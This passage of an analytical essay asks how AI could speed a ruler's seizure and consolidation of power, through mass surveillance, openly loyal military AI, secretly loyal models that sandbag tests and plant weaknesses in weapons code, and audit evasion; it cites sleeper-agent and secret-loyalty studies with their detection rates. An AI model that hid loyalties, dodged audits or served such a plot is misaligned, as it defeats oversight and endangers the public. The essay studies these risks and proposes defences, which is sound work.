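Labour was the slowest part of the build-up, and AI could replace only some of it. By 2016 Urumqi employed 1,000 people to watch its cameras around the clock. If they worked in three shifts, each person on duty had about 480 cameras, so most footage must have gone unseen. Software that watched every camera would have let the police notice far more, but it would have replaced only a small share of the staff, because an estimated 86,000 people in the city worked on some form of neighbourhood surveillance. Zenz found from job adverts that assistant police mainly patrolled and staffed checkpoints, physical work that software cannot do.

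Language models could take over more of the office work behind the checks. They could process visit reports, detect when two officials had recorded different addresses, and sort the day's flags so that staff visited the most suspicious households first. This would have relieved overworked staff. One official said colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were "tired and reddened".

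Better surveillance can also create more work for police. China's national police database project, the Golden Shield, was built much more slowly than Xinjiang's system. The public security ministry proposed it in 1998, the central government began funding it in 2001, and counties received it in phases. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, used this staggered rollout to compare counties that had the system with those still waiting for it. Counties that completed it spent more on public security and imprisoned more political activists, while spending less on welfare and other public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can identify committed opponents no longer needs to buy off everyone. If the software had mainly replaced police, security spending should have fallen. Xu's theory applies to stable dictatorships, though, and a new ruler may not be able to cut welfare safely.

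Experts on China's security forces also tend to emphasize people more than technology. According to Rachel Cheung (2024), who interviewed him, Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that Chinese authoritarianism depends less on face recognition and location tracking than on the Party's human networks. Zenz likewise told Congress that official claims overstated what digital policing in Xinjiang could do. Both assessments predate the most capable AI systems, but the physical part of security work has changed much less since then than the office part.

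### The same effort in a country of 60 million

Zenz and Leibold put Xinjiang's population at 23.2 million in 2015, so the region advertised one security job for every 255 residents in Chen's first year. The table applies the same ratios to a country of 60 million people.

| | Xinjiang | Country of 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Security posts advertised in one year | 90,866 | about 235,000 |
| Posts filled, if 70 percent found a recruit | about 64,000 | about 165,000 |
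| Convenience police stations | about 7,500 | about 19,000 |
| Officials and state employees sent on home visits | 200,000 | about 517,000 |

The 70 percent is the average hiring rate across the samples that Zenz and Leibold checked in 2016 and 2017. The first two rows count only new posts, not the police the region already had.

A new ruler would find it harder to recruit enough trustworthy people than to pay them. Lower-tier security jobs in Xinjiang paid about 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, so 235,000 of them would have cost roughly $2 billion a year. Xinjiang recruited many of these workers from the population it was watching. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture, 83 percent of those hired were Uyghurs. The jobs paid about 50 percent more than ordinary work in small private firms, and some Uyghurs joined because they hoped a uniform would protect them. Several of Zenz's sources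 said that minority officers who tried to resign were threatened with being sent to the camps. Chen could therefore use staff who were not loyal, as long as they believed the Party would still be in charge next year. Staff have much less reason to believe this of a ruler who has just seized power.

A ruler might settle for watching only the capital, as past rulers short of staff did. At the same ratio, a capital of five million people would need about 20,000 posts, which an army could fill from its own ranks for a while.

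### What Xinjiang had that a new ruler lacks

Nobody inside Xinjiang could have overthrown the Chinese state. When the local police lost control in 2009, the central government flew in almost 30,000 paramilitary and special police from 31 cities. A new national ruler can't bring in police from the rest of a larger country, and the forces that might rescue the government are also the ones most likely to remove it. Even a ruler with outside suppliers can struggle, as Myanmar's junta has since 2021.

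Xinjiang also received outside money through a central government programme in which richer provinces pay for projects there. It has less than 2 percent of China's population, so the rest of the country could cover its losses for years. The money mattered because the crackdown damaged the local economy. Checkpoints nearly doubled travel times, and private fixed investment fell by 22 percent in 2016. Han Chinese residents, whom the measures were supposed to protect, told Zenz and Leibold that they disliked Chen too, and many wanted to leave. A ruler who did this to a whole country would alienate the taxpayers who had to fund it.

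For these reasons, one year looks closer to the minimum than to the typical time for building everything Xinjiang had. But Chen was trying to do more than most new rulers need, since he treated an entire ethnic group as suspect. He also had only 2016 technology and had to install a good deal of equipment that many countries now have.

### Adding AI to cameras and phones already in place

Surveillance software can spread quickly over devices that people already carry, as it did in Xinjiang. Police in Urumqi forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which checked the files on their phones against a list of about 50,000 files that police considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch (2023) found records of nearly 11 million searches over nine months of 2017 and 2018, covering 1.2 million phones in a city of 3.5 million people.

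The searches found listed files on only about 1,400 phones, or one in 860, and more than half of the matching files were common religious material such as readings from the Quran. The app compared hashes, short codes computed from each file, which match only if two files are identical. It could therefore find only copies of files already on the list. A language model could also recognise a new message in which someone proposed a meeting.

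A rough calculation suggests a state could afford to have an AI model read everything. Suppose each of 60 million people writes and receives 3,000 tokens of messages a day. At the early-2025 prices Todd used, reading them all with OpenAI's most expensive model would have cost about $10 million a day, or $3.7 billion a year. If costs fall threefold a year, as Todd expected, the annual cost would be about $400 million by early 2027, and a ruler could cut it further by using a cheaper model for the first pass.

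Getting hold of the messages is harder. Chinese services give the police access, but in many countries people use foreign apps with end-to-end encryption, so even the company can't read what they send. The authorities in Xinjiang treated WhatsApp, Viber and dozens of other tools as suspicious and had police check phones at checkpoints, which meant they still needed officers in the street. After protests against Covid restrictions in late 2022, police elsewhere in China also appear to have searched people's phones by hand.

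Cameras are easier, because the state often owns them or can order their owners to cooperate. According to Kang, China has about one camera for every two people. Nvidia and Intel worked with the country's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems until US sanctions stopped them. A ruler with a modern camera network and a database of identity photographs could do something similar without installing new cameras. Shop cameras that only record locally would be much less useful until someone connected them to the network.

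Kang's investigation also describes the mature system's effect on one family, the Yangs, farmers in eastern China who have spent years protesting against the seizure of their land. The government receives their text messages, phone calls, purchases, train tickets and hotel bookings, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to travel to Beijing 20 times in the past few years to complain, and each time masked men have seized them, often before they set off.

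Security agencies appear to want language models for this work. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were building a tool to monitor social media for calls to protest and report them to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. These cases show what the users intended, but not whether such tools worked or how many fewer police officers would be needed. No published study has measured how long it takes a government to add modern AI to a national network of cameras and messages, so Xinjiang's year remains the best benchmark, even though the technology has since advanced.

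### Deterrence before the system works

Surveillance can start to protect a ruler before it works, because people respond to the risk they think they face. A protester who believes cameras will identify everyone in the square may stay at home even if nobody has connected the cameras. Announcing the surveillance publicly also lets people know that others have heard the threat, so everyone expects a smaller crowd, which is more dangerous to join.

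Suppose the police can identify and punish only 2,000 people. If 100,000 people protest, each faces a 2 percent risk of punishment. If the threat keeps most people away and only 5,000 protest, the risk is 40 percent, and those who stayed home were right to be afraid. The same police capacity could therefore result in a large protest or a small one, depending on how many others people expect to join.

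Argentina's government tried a threat of this kind in December 2023. Days before a march against the new president, Javier Milei, ministers announced that people who blocked streets would lose their welfare benefits, and that police would use video to help identify them. Courts had halted Buenos Aires's live face-recognition system the year before, so the threat exceeded what the city's working technology could do. Thousands marched anyway. The government also put many police on the streets, so nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the threat.

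Hungary shows how such a threat can fail. In March 2025 its parliament gave the government the power to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to find and fine people who attended. In June a record crowd marched in Budapest, with up to 200,000 people by the organisers' estimate. The police then said they would not fine the participants. The maximum fine was only about 500 euros, and people had three months to agree publicly that they would go. A ruler who threatened prison a week before a demonstration might have kept more people away. But when a crowd that size defies a threat and goes unpunished, everyone learns that the threat was not carried out.

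In Xinjiang, much of the surveillance's effect came from uncertainty. Residents told Human Rights Watch that they did not know which apps or files were illegal, so many avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours. One man who had been released from detention set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. Police advised him to keep away from public places, and after a second alarm he stayed at home for weeks. People were this cautious because they had seen neighbours disappear. A new ruler would have no such record, and so would probably have to follow any announcement of surveillance with some visible arrests quite soon.

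*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment with college students in two regions of China, in which digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than in-person surveillance did. Xu argues that digital surveillance offends people less because no person intrudes on their private lives. A ruler who replaced informers and home visits with software might therefore provoke less anger. But people who barely notice that the state is watching them have little reason to change what they do, so a ruler who wants to frighten them has to keep reminding them of the cameras, which works against this advantage.

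## Control of automated systems arranged before the seizure

China built Xinjiang's police stations and checkpoints in public view. A new ruler who needed such things after a seizure would have to build them while opponents could still act. A plotter could avoid part of that danger by arranging control of automated systems beforehand. If the army, police and civil service already depend on systems that will obey the plotter, much of their obedience is secured before anyone knows about the seizure. Consolidation might then take only days after the visible seizure, or there might be no visible seizure at all.

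The work still takes time, but the plotter does it before taking power, when discovery could mean prison. How much this helps the plotter depends on how easily others could notice the preparations.

### Open rules, secret loyalties and hacking

A plotter could push for command rules that openly favour one person, build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or break into systems already in use.

A leader could gain control of military AI openly, through rules about whose orders the systems follow. Early military AI systems do narrow tasks under close supervision, so it is reasonable for them to follow their operators' orders and for the operators to answer for any crime. Davidson told 80,000 Hours he worries that armies will keep this rule when the systems can act alone. If robot soldiers obey any order and the chain of command ends with the president, the president can order a coup. He told Filan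 that the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but that its text might not rule out a robot army loyal to the president. Arguing for such a rule in public does give opponents a chance to object before anyone uses it for a coup.

Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are the people most likely to make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. An executive has no legal claim to command an army and could hardly ask openly for a rule that military systems obey him or her. The loyalty would therefore have to go undetected in tests by the company's own staff, outside auditors and the army.

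A hacker who had no part in building the systems could also take control of them, but would need to be much better at finding software weaknesses than the people defending them. Forethought imagines a plotter disabling some military systems and taking over others at once. The hundreds of different systems in an army make this seem implausible, but many might share the same flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry. In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

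AI has since become much better at hacking. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos could discover and exploit software weaknesses by itself. Anthropic restricted access to the model and let organisations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use it to strengthen their defences. A less careful developer could have kept the hacking advantage for itself. But an intruder loses control of a hacked system once someone repairs it, so hacking would probably give a plotter only a brief opportunity.

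### How a loyalty could pass from one model to the next

An army would presumably test an AI system carefully before trusting it with weapons. Forethought argues that these tests could come too late, because a secret loyalty could begin inside an AI company long before the army buys the system.

In Forethought's account, AI systems that openly obey the chief executive gradually replace the company's human researchers. The executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation helps design its successors and gives them the same loyalty. Eventually one of the successors designs the software for military robots. By then, the last human decision that an investigator could trace may be years old.

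Before any coup, secretly loyal systems could also deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities, so that outsiders underestimated them, and could give the executive's opponents bad advice. Davidson expects that anyone who raised the alarm when the army was about to buy the systems would be asked for evidence, and that their worry would sound hypothetical next to a rival country's weapons.

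Extending hidden control from an AI company's systems to the army's may be the hardest step. Davidson told Filan he doesn't expect one general-purpose model to control every drone and robot. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and contractors may notice flaws when they review the designs. An army that fears Chinese spies in AI companies also has reason to look for hidden control, even if it trusts the chief executive. Davidson thinks keeping control of so many different systems might be impossible.

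Researchers have shown that a model can pass on some of its preferences to another through training data that looks unrelated to those preferences, if both models come from the same base model. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a loyalty that survives several generations of retraining and testing.

### Why a tenth of the systems might be enough

Davidson claims that controlling 10 percent of automated systems could be enough for a plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing. This extends Naunihal Singh's explanation of how a small part of an army can win. In a human army, the plotter has to persuade the uncommitted majority to stay out of the way, but this wouldn't be necessary with machines designed to do nothing when authority is in dispute.

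Designers have good reasons to make doing nothing the default, since few people want an army of machines that chooses sides by itself. But the 10 percent figure depends heavily on that default. Suppose an army has 1,000 robot units and 100 of them are loyal to the plotter. If the other 900 do nothing, the plotter faces no opposition from machines, but if just 100 of them have standing orders to defend the legislature, the plotter faces as many machines as he controls. Such orders are also risky, because a false report of a coup could turn those units against a lawful government.

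Davidson's figure is an untested illustration. It leaves out the human soldiers in a partly automated army, who might resist. It also leaves out location, though loyal machines in the capital would be far more useful to a plotter than the same number at distant bases.

### A chief executive's hidden takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one such plot in detail. It is a variation on the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. By July 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers. Its chief executive expects the government to take control of the company from him and decides to act first. The last column of the table draws partly on the group's proposals.

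| When | What happens | What it requires | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chief executive discusses a plan with an internal AI model that never refuses and keeps no logs. | The company lets him use such a model. | Applying the company's rules to its internal models too |
| August 2027 | He gets staff to give him access and has some monitoring disabled. AI systems then alter the next model's training so that it serves him. | AI does most of the research, and the altered training works. | Requiring several people to approve such access |
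| Late 2027 | A government committee takes over supervision. The loyal model builds a loyal successor. | The committee trusts the model's advice. | Checks by a separately built model |
| Early 2028 | The government merges rival projects into OpenBrain's. The rivals' AI systems audit the newest model and find nothing. | OpenBrain is three to six months ahead, and its model can fool weaker ones. | An earlier audit, or keeping the rivals independent |
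| Late 2028 | The army has the model develop AI for autonomous weapons, and the model leaves hidden weaknesses in the code. | The Pentagon misses them. | Review by another supplier |

A politician close to the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him an adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until the president has no real power. He could probably use the weaknesses in the army's weapons to seize power openly in a coup, but he never does because he doesn't need to.

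There is no visible seizure from which to measure the consolidation period, but measured from August 2027, when he has the training altered, it lasts more than a year. The AI Futures Project describes his position at that point as essentially winning. Yet for months afterwards a successful audit could still have ruined him, so his opponents had a chance to resist that they didn't know about.

The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they want but cannot reliably check which goals it has. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive is willing to seize power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can check a model's goals, the chief executive can't tell whether it is loyal to him or is using him and will later turn on him.

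Filan hoped this uncertainty would deter plotters. Davidson was not convinced, because a company willing to deploy a model must already think the risk of hidden goals is acceptable, and training the model to be loyal to the executive might not add much to that risk. But he agreed with Filan that a plotter would want to push the model into the army faster than a cautious company would, so an executive who took the danger seriously might hold back.

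Members of the AI Futures team estimate a 2 to 20 percent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses about a chain of mostly hypothetical events. AI companies have internal models without the usual safeguards, but no company is known to have handed its research over to AI entirely, and no army is known to rely on one general-purpose model to design its weapons.

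The plot was easiest to stop inside the company, in August 2027. OpenBrain had set up its monitoring mainly to catch spies and hackers, and the chief executive could get parts of it disabled. The AI Futures Project recommends oversight that no employee can tamper with, and a security system that no single person or AI fully understands. It thinks a government that was concerned enough could prevent insiders from making AI loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own.

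### How well audits find hidden loyalties

Research on hidden behaviour in language models began with much simpler cases. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" paper, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Researchers later found that fairly simple measurements of the model's internal activity could detect it, but it is unclear whether these would work on a model trained to evade them.

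In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to be loyal to a particular politician. In about 70 percent of 200 test conversations designed to trigger this loyalty, the models encouraged users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help the politician. When the user lacked such views, or the acts would have helped a different politician, the models encouraged them at most 2.5 percent of the time.

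The auditors could talk to the models but not examine their internals. They tried five methods, including asking direct questions and starting an answer for the model to finish, and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician, the detection rate was between 0 and 17 percent, depending on the model and method. An automated auditing tool called Petri ran 20 audits for each model and level of knowledge. Even when Petri was given both the politician and the kind of conversation that would trigger the loyalty, its scores did not consistently separate the medium-sized loyal model from the ordinary version. In those audits, ordinary models also sometimes gave answers that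 looked loyal.

Direct questioning looks more promising if auditors can guess the beneficiary. Questions about the right politician exposed the loyalty in at least 10 percent of answers from each of the three main models. If every answer had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it, 50 questions would have a more than 99 percent chance. Auditors could start with the company's executives and the head of state, then ask about other likely beneficiaries.

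That calculation is probably too optimistic. The detection rate was between 0 and 3 percent in models trained with a smaller share of harmful examples. Lamerton and Roger also knew what the loyalty was when they checked each apparent detection by hand, whereas real auditors would have to work out which suspicious answers were significant.

Screening the training data worked better. An AI model rated how worrying samples of 100 conversations looked, and picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than when they were common. This fits the earlier result that teams with access to the training data did well. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see a model's internals, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. But a chief executive might be able to refuse them access or delete the records.

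The Qwen models were small, and their loyalty consisted of encouraging certain users to do harm. A loyalty useful for a coup would have to influence a model's behaviour in many more situations, which would give testers more chances to notice it. But a more capable model might be better at recognising tests. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that testers who tried a million different inputs would probably find a hidden agenda in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results don't contradict him, because their auditors tried far fewer inputs.

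### Several suppliers and divided command

Models from independent developers could audit one another. If one chief executive has corrupted their company's model, there is little reason to think a rival has done the same, and even less to think the two models would cooperate. Davidson contrasts this with AI systems that develop harmful goals by accident, because the same mistake might affect every company.

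Using one model to audit another works only if the auditor is nearly as capable. If one company is far ahead, it may be the only organisation able to check its own systems, as OpenBrain was by 2028. A government that suspected the leading model could train a new one from scratch under close supervision, but this would be slow and expensive, and it could not use the suspect model to help. Davidson doubts that anyone would accept the delay and expense without firm evidence while a foreign rival was catching up.

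How an army uses its suppliers matters as much as how many it has. If two companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of having been corrupted, and each supplies half the army's machines, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one half is disloyal. That half would be more than enough for a coup if Davidson's argument about inactive systems is right. If every machine instead needs both companies' systems to agree before it uses force, a plotter has to corrupt both companies, which lowers the chance to 1 percent. But either company's system could then stop the machine during a real war.

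Governments could also divide human command over military AI. Forethought suggests sending orders through several officials or requiring several senior officials to approve them, perhaps with a judge able to veto orders, so that no single person would control enough machines for a coup. This protects mainly against rules that openly favour one leader. It would do little against an AI's secret loyalty or a hacker, because both can bypass the official chain of command.

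A determined leader could try to abolish all these protections. Forethought thinks they would still help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if given an easy chance.

### Keeping preparations secret

A plot with many members can fail because one of them reveals it. AI could remove this risk by letting one person do the work alone. Davidson estimates that an executive who secretly diverted 1 percent of a future AI company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million talented people working on the plot.

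Even ordinary companies have kept large illegal projects secret. Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. Many employees must have known, yet the deception lasted for years. Outside researchers began to uncover it when they measured emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. Davidson thinks such projects usually develop in small steps, each of which people can justify to themselves. At an AI company, one step might be keeping quiet about a new ability when the reporting rules are ambiguous.

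Companies can make such secrecy harder by separating the staff who shape a model's behaviour from those who test it. If the people shaping it can see the tests, they can train the model to pass them.

A plotter who has to wait for the army to automate also runs a growing risk of discovery. If the chance of discovery were 2 percent each month, an invented figure, the plotter would have a 38 percent chance of being caught within two years and a 70 percent chance within five. The two-year figure is the same as the chance of removal in the earlier example of a 24-month consolidation period. A plotter who prepares in secret may therefore face as much danger as one who seizes power first, but before the seizure instead of after it.

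Stored copies of the model would add to this danger. Davidson told Filan that someone might test an old copy five years later with better methods and find the loyalty. He suggests that companies deposit copies with a secure outside body, which could use a digital fingerprint to check that each copy matches the model in use. The company could then not destroy the evidence by itself. This would protect the public only while the outside body stayed independent, because a ruler who took control of the state could order it to hand over the copies.

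## Whether AI speeds up resistance as well

A new ruler's opponents can use AI too. In the earlier illustration, cutting the consolidation period from 24 months to six lowered the ruler's chance of removal from 38 to 11 percent. If AI also helped opponents double the monthly risk of removal, the chance over six months would be a little over 20 percent. The ruler would still benefit from the shorter period, but much less.

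### Why opponents might not be able to use AI to stop a coup

Filan raised this objection with Davidson, saying that when someone warns that powerful AI will let people do something bad, it is natural to ask why others wouldn't use it to stop them.

Davidson's answer depends on how the ruler took power. A ruler who had exclusive access to the most capable AI has better AI than anyone else. If the ruler instead relied on AI systems with a singular loyalty to them, opponents may have AI that is just as good, but the ruler has decided how the systems inside the army and the government behave. Filan added that the ruler's command of those systems might arguably be legal, so anyone who interfered with them could appear to be staging a coup.

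Filan then suggested that people willing to break the law might substitute their own AI, or make systems seem loyal to the ruler when they were not. Davidson doubted this would work for military robots, because the government controls the hardware and nobody else can install software on it. An automated government office would be similar, because an outsider's AI could recommend a different decision but would have no legal authority to act. He made an exception for offices where people still did the work with AI's help, since those people could switch to another system.

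This answer is good for robots and fully automated offices, but weaker for the rest of the state. Early in the consolidation period, legislatures, courts and provincial governments still have their own legal powers, and their members can use AI to exercise them. Opponents also don't need to match the ruler's AI in every field if they can get enough people to refuse at the same time. How hard that is depends partly on how protests grow.

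### How a protest spreads or stalls

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that must join first. Someone who cares a great deal and has little to lose from arrest has a low threshold, while a respectable citizen with a career usually has a high one.

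In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 sees one participant and joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins, until all 100 take part. If the person with threshold 1 instead waits for two others, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person acts.

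Arresting the person with threshold 1 would stop the protest in the same way. If the police instead arrested the person with threshold 50, the protest would reach 50 people before it stalled. Arresting someone who would join early therefore helps a ruler far more than arresting someone who would join late. A general threat could prevent the protest entirely if it raised everyone's threshold by one, because nobody would then be willing to start. A new ruler who used AI to search old messages for likely opponents would probably find many of the people with low thresholds, because they tend to have complained openly.

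Private communication can undo the effect of the threat. In the version where one person becomes more cautious, two people have a threshold of 2. If they promise each other beforehand to come, each can count the other as well as the first protester. Both join, the person with threshold 3 now sees three participants, and the protest grows to 100. But the two people have to trust each other, and AI could make that harder. If a ruler can cheaply create convincing false friends, people have less reason to trust a promise from somebody online.

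The example exaggerates how much one person matters, because it contains exactly enough people at each step. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make such chains less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who normally waits for two others may one day join after seeing only one, so the chain can continue even if a person is missing. To be confident of stopping a real protest, a ruler would therefore need to arrest or frighten many of the likely early joiners before the crowd was large.

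### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's opposition reversed an attempted executive coup in a single night. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The constitution gives presidents that power but lets a majority of the National Assembly vote to end martial law, so the troops had to stop the legislators from meeting. The table draws on Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, Dawn, Newsday, The Korea Times (2024) and other news timelines, which differ by a few minutes on some events.

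| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television. |
| 10:40 p.m. | Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreams his drive to the Assembly and asks legislators and protesters to join him. |
| About 11:15 p.m. | Legislators start streaming towards the building. |
| 11:28 p.m. | The army announces a ban on political activity and controls on the media, but does not enforce them at once. |
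| About midnight | More than 150 legislators have arrived, enough for a vote, though many are struggling to get in. |
| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers smash a window and enter the main building. |
| 1:02 a.m. | All 190 legislators present vote to end martial law. |
| Over the next hour | Soldiers begin to withdraw. |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon says he will accept the vote. |

The opposition needed two hours and 39 minutes to win the vote. Some legislators climbed over the fence because police and troops had blocked the gates. Their aides piled furniture in the corridors, and Assembly staff sprayed a fire extinguisher at the soldiers. DW reports that thousands of protesters also took to the streets.

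None of this could have stopped special forces determined to clear the chamber. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, which Yoon disputed. The commander did not carry out the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

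Officers responsible for Seoul's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flight. An automated system that approved every military request would have removed this delay, so the troops might have landed before enough legislators had arrived. Singh's account, in which soldiers wait to see which side will win, would not apply to such a system or to robots used in place of soldiers at the chamber door.

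Published accounts of the night don't describe AI helping to organise the resistance. People relied on television, phones and livestreams, and the government left the networks running. AI mattered only because people knew it could produce fakes. Lee said later that when his wife showed him the announcement, he first took it for a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. He soon realised it was real, and was on his way to the Assembly within 17 minutes of the declaration. But in a country where fake announcements were common, many more people might wait for confirmation, and a delay of even half an hour would have mattered that night.

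### Kathmandu, September 2025

Protesters in Nepal brought down the government in two days, and the country had a new prime minister three days later. On 4 September 2025, the government had ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Young people were already angry about corruption, and pictures of politicians' children showing off their wealth had spread widely online.

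On 8 September, thousands gathered in central Kathmandu from about 9 a.m., according to Harvard Chan School's *The 2025 Gen Z Uprising in Nepal*, and then moved towards parliament. Himal Southasian's *A social media timeline of Nepal’s Gen Z uprising* records that security forces killed 19 demonstrators that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the killings had already spread the protests across the country. On 9 September a crowd burned down the parliament building and several politicians' homes. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned, and the army imposed a curfew.

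The protesters had no leader who could negotiate for them, so many met on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. More than 10,000 people, including many Nepalis abroad, joined a debate there about the country's future, and about 6,000 more watched on YouTube, according to Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’*. Participants questioned protest leaders and tried to contact possible candidates during the discussion. In several polls they favoured Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice known for her rulings against corruption. The president swore her in on 12 September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the appointment as extra-constitutional and puts the week's death toll at 74.

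In Nepal, Discord let a movement without leaders take only about three days to choose a candidate to put forward in negotiations. Protesters may well have used AI to translate or to make images, but it has no visible role in the main accounts of how they organised. The Discord process worked because the army and the president were willing to accept its result. But anyone with an account could join, and the 10,000 participants were equivalent to only about one in 3,000 Nepalis. A ruler could now fill a similar server with AI-generated participants who argue, vote and propose the ruler's preferred candidate.

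South Korea and Nepal show that opponents without advanced AI can act within hours or days if they can communicate and soldiers hesitate. Neither country shows how quickly people could remove a ruler who had seized power and won over the army. Yoon never gained control of the legislature, and Oli had not seized power at all. Nepal's governments also fall easily. The Carnegie Endowment counts 27 prime ministers since 1990, who lasted barely a year on average.

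### Faster movements have not won more often

Digital tools had been making protests faster to organise for years before modern AI, but success rates fell over the same period. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 to remove a country's leader or win independence for a territory. A campaign succeeds if it achieves its aim within a year of its peak. Of the 565 that had finished, about 51 percent of the mostly nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

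| | 1990s | 2010 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | up to 65% | under 34% |
| Average share of the population taking part at the peak | 2.7% | 1.3% |

In a country of 60 million people, the fall in participation would reduce the number of participants at the peak from 1.6 million to about 780,000. Violent campaigns did even worse in the 2010s, when only 8 percent succeeded.

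Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements, though governments may also have learned to repress more cleverly. Movements are smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations, which people can arrange at short notice. They neglect general strikes, which put more pressure on a government. Digital organising brings out crowds quickly but does less to create organisations that can plan, negotiate and keep going. It also makes participants easier to watch. Violent fringes tend to provoke repression and put off supporters, and more than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had one, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

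These are correlations, and it's hard to separate the effect of digital organising from that of tougher governments. But the young people who rely most on digital tools also seem to help movements win. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) report that 56 of 100 nonviolent campaigns with extensive youth participation succeeded between 1990 and 2020, compared with 35 of the other 99. They agree, though, that leaderless movements move quickly but find it hard to stop violence. In Nepal, for example, rioters quickly overtook a peaceful march. Leaderless movements also find it hard to make promises that the other side will believe in a negotiation.

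Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the underlying data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and concluded that it does not show a large advantage for nonviolent campaigns over violent ones. Their conclusion does not affect the finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often than they used to. Harvard's Ash Center gives a much higher failure rate, about 90 percent since 2010 for mass movements demanding democracy, presumably because it covers a narrower set of movements or uses a stricter test of success.

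Some activists have treated 3.5 percent of the population as a target, because no government seemed to have survived a challenge from that many people at once. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns against this. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent. Organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter as much as the size of the largest crowd.

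AI would help resistance movements more by supplying the planning they lack than by helping them gather crowds at short notice, which they already do well. Davidson told Filan that he expects AI to become good at such planning later than at coding or mathematics, because developers have no quick way to check whether a political strategy worked. Even a very good plan needs people who will follow it for months, and many past victories came after years of organising.

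### What AI could do for opponents

There is little direct evidence about how much AI helps resistance movements. Research on AI and democracy movements has concentrated on surveillance and repression, according to the Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements*, which summarises a December 2025 workshop on how AI could help these movements. Some of the likely benefits are fairly easy to see, though.

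AI could do much of the office work of a campaign. It could summarise thousands of messages from local groups, match volunteers with tasks and keep track of who has offered food, transport or a place to stay. This would be most useful to movements without a permanent staff. But if the police obtained a central record of volunteers, they could use it to identify opponents, so a careful movement might keep its records incomplete.

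AI translation could help bring groups together, though it would not settle old disputes between regions. Chenoweth and Cebul cite Sirianne Dahlum's finding that nonviolent movements with members from many parts of society were more likely to achieve democracy and keep it. In a country with several languages, a movement could now publish the same appeal in all of them within minutes. It could also follow what people in distant regions were saying, which a ruler who watches mainly the capital might miss.

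Lawyers could use AI to read new decrees overnight and draft challenges for hundreds of prisoners at once. This could help particularly against an executive coup, because a leader who removes checks on their power one by one depends on people missing the significance of each step. An AI system could compare every new rule and appointment with the previous law and explain what had changed. AI would do much less to speed up the courts. The appeals court in Washington upheld a block on sharing US tax records more than a year after the IRS had handed over addresses, and faster drafting would probably have saved little of that time.

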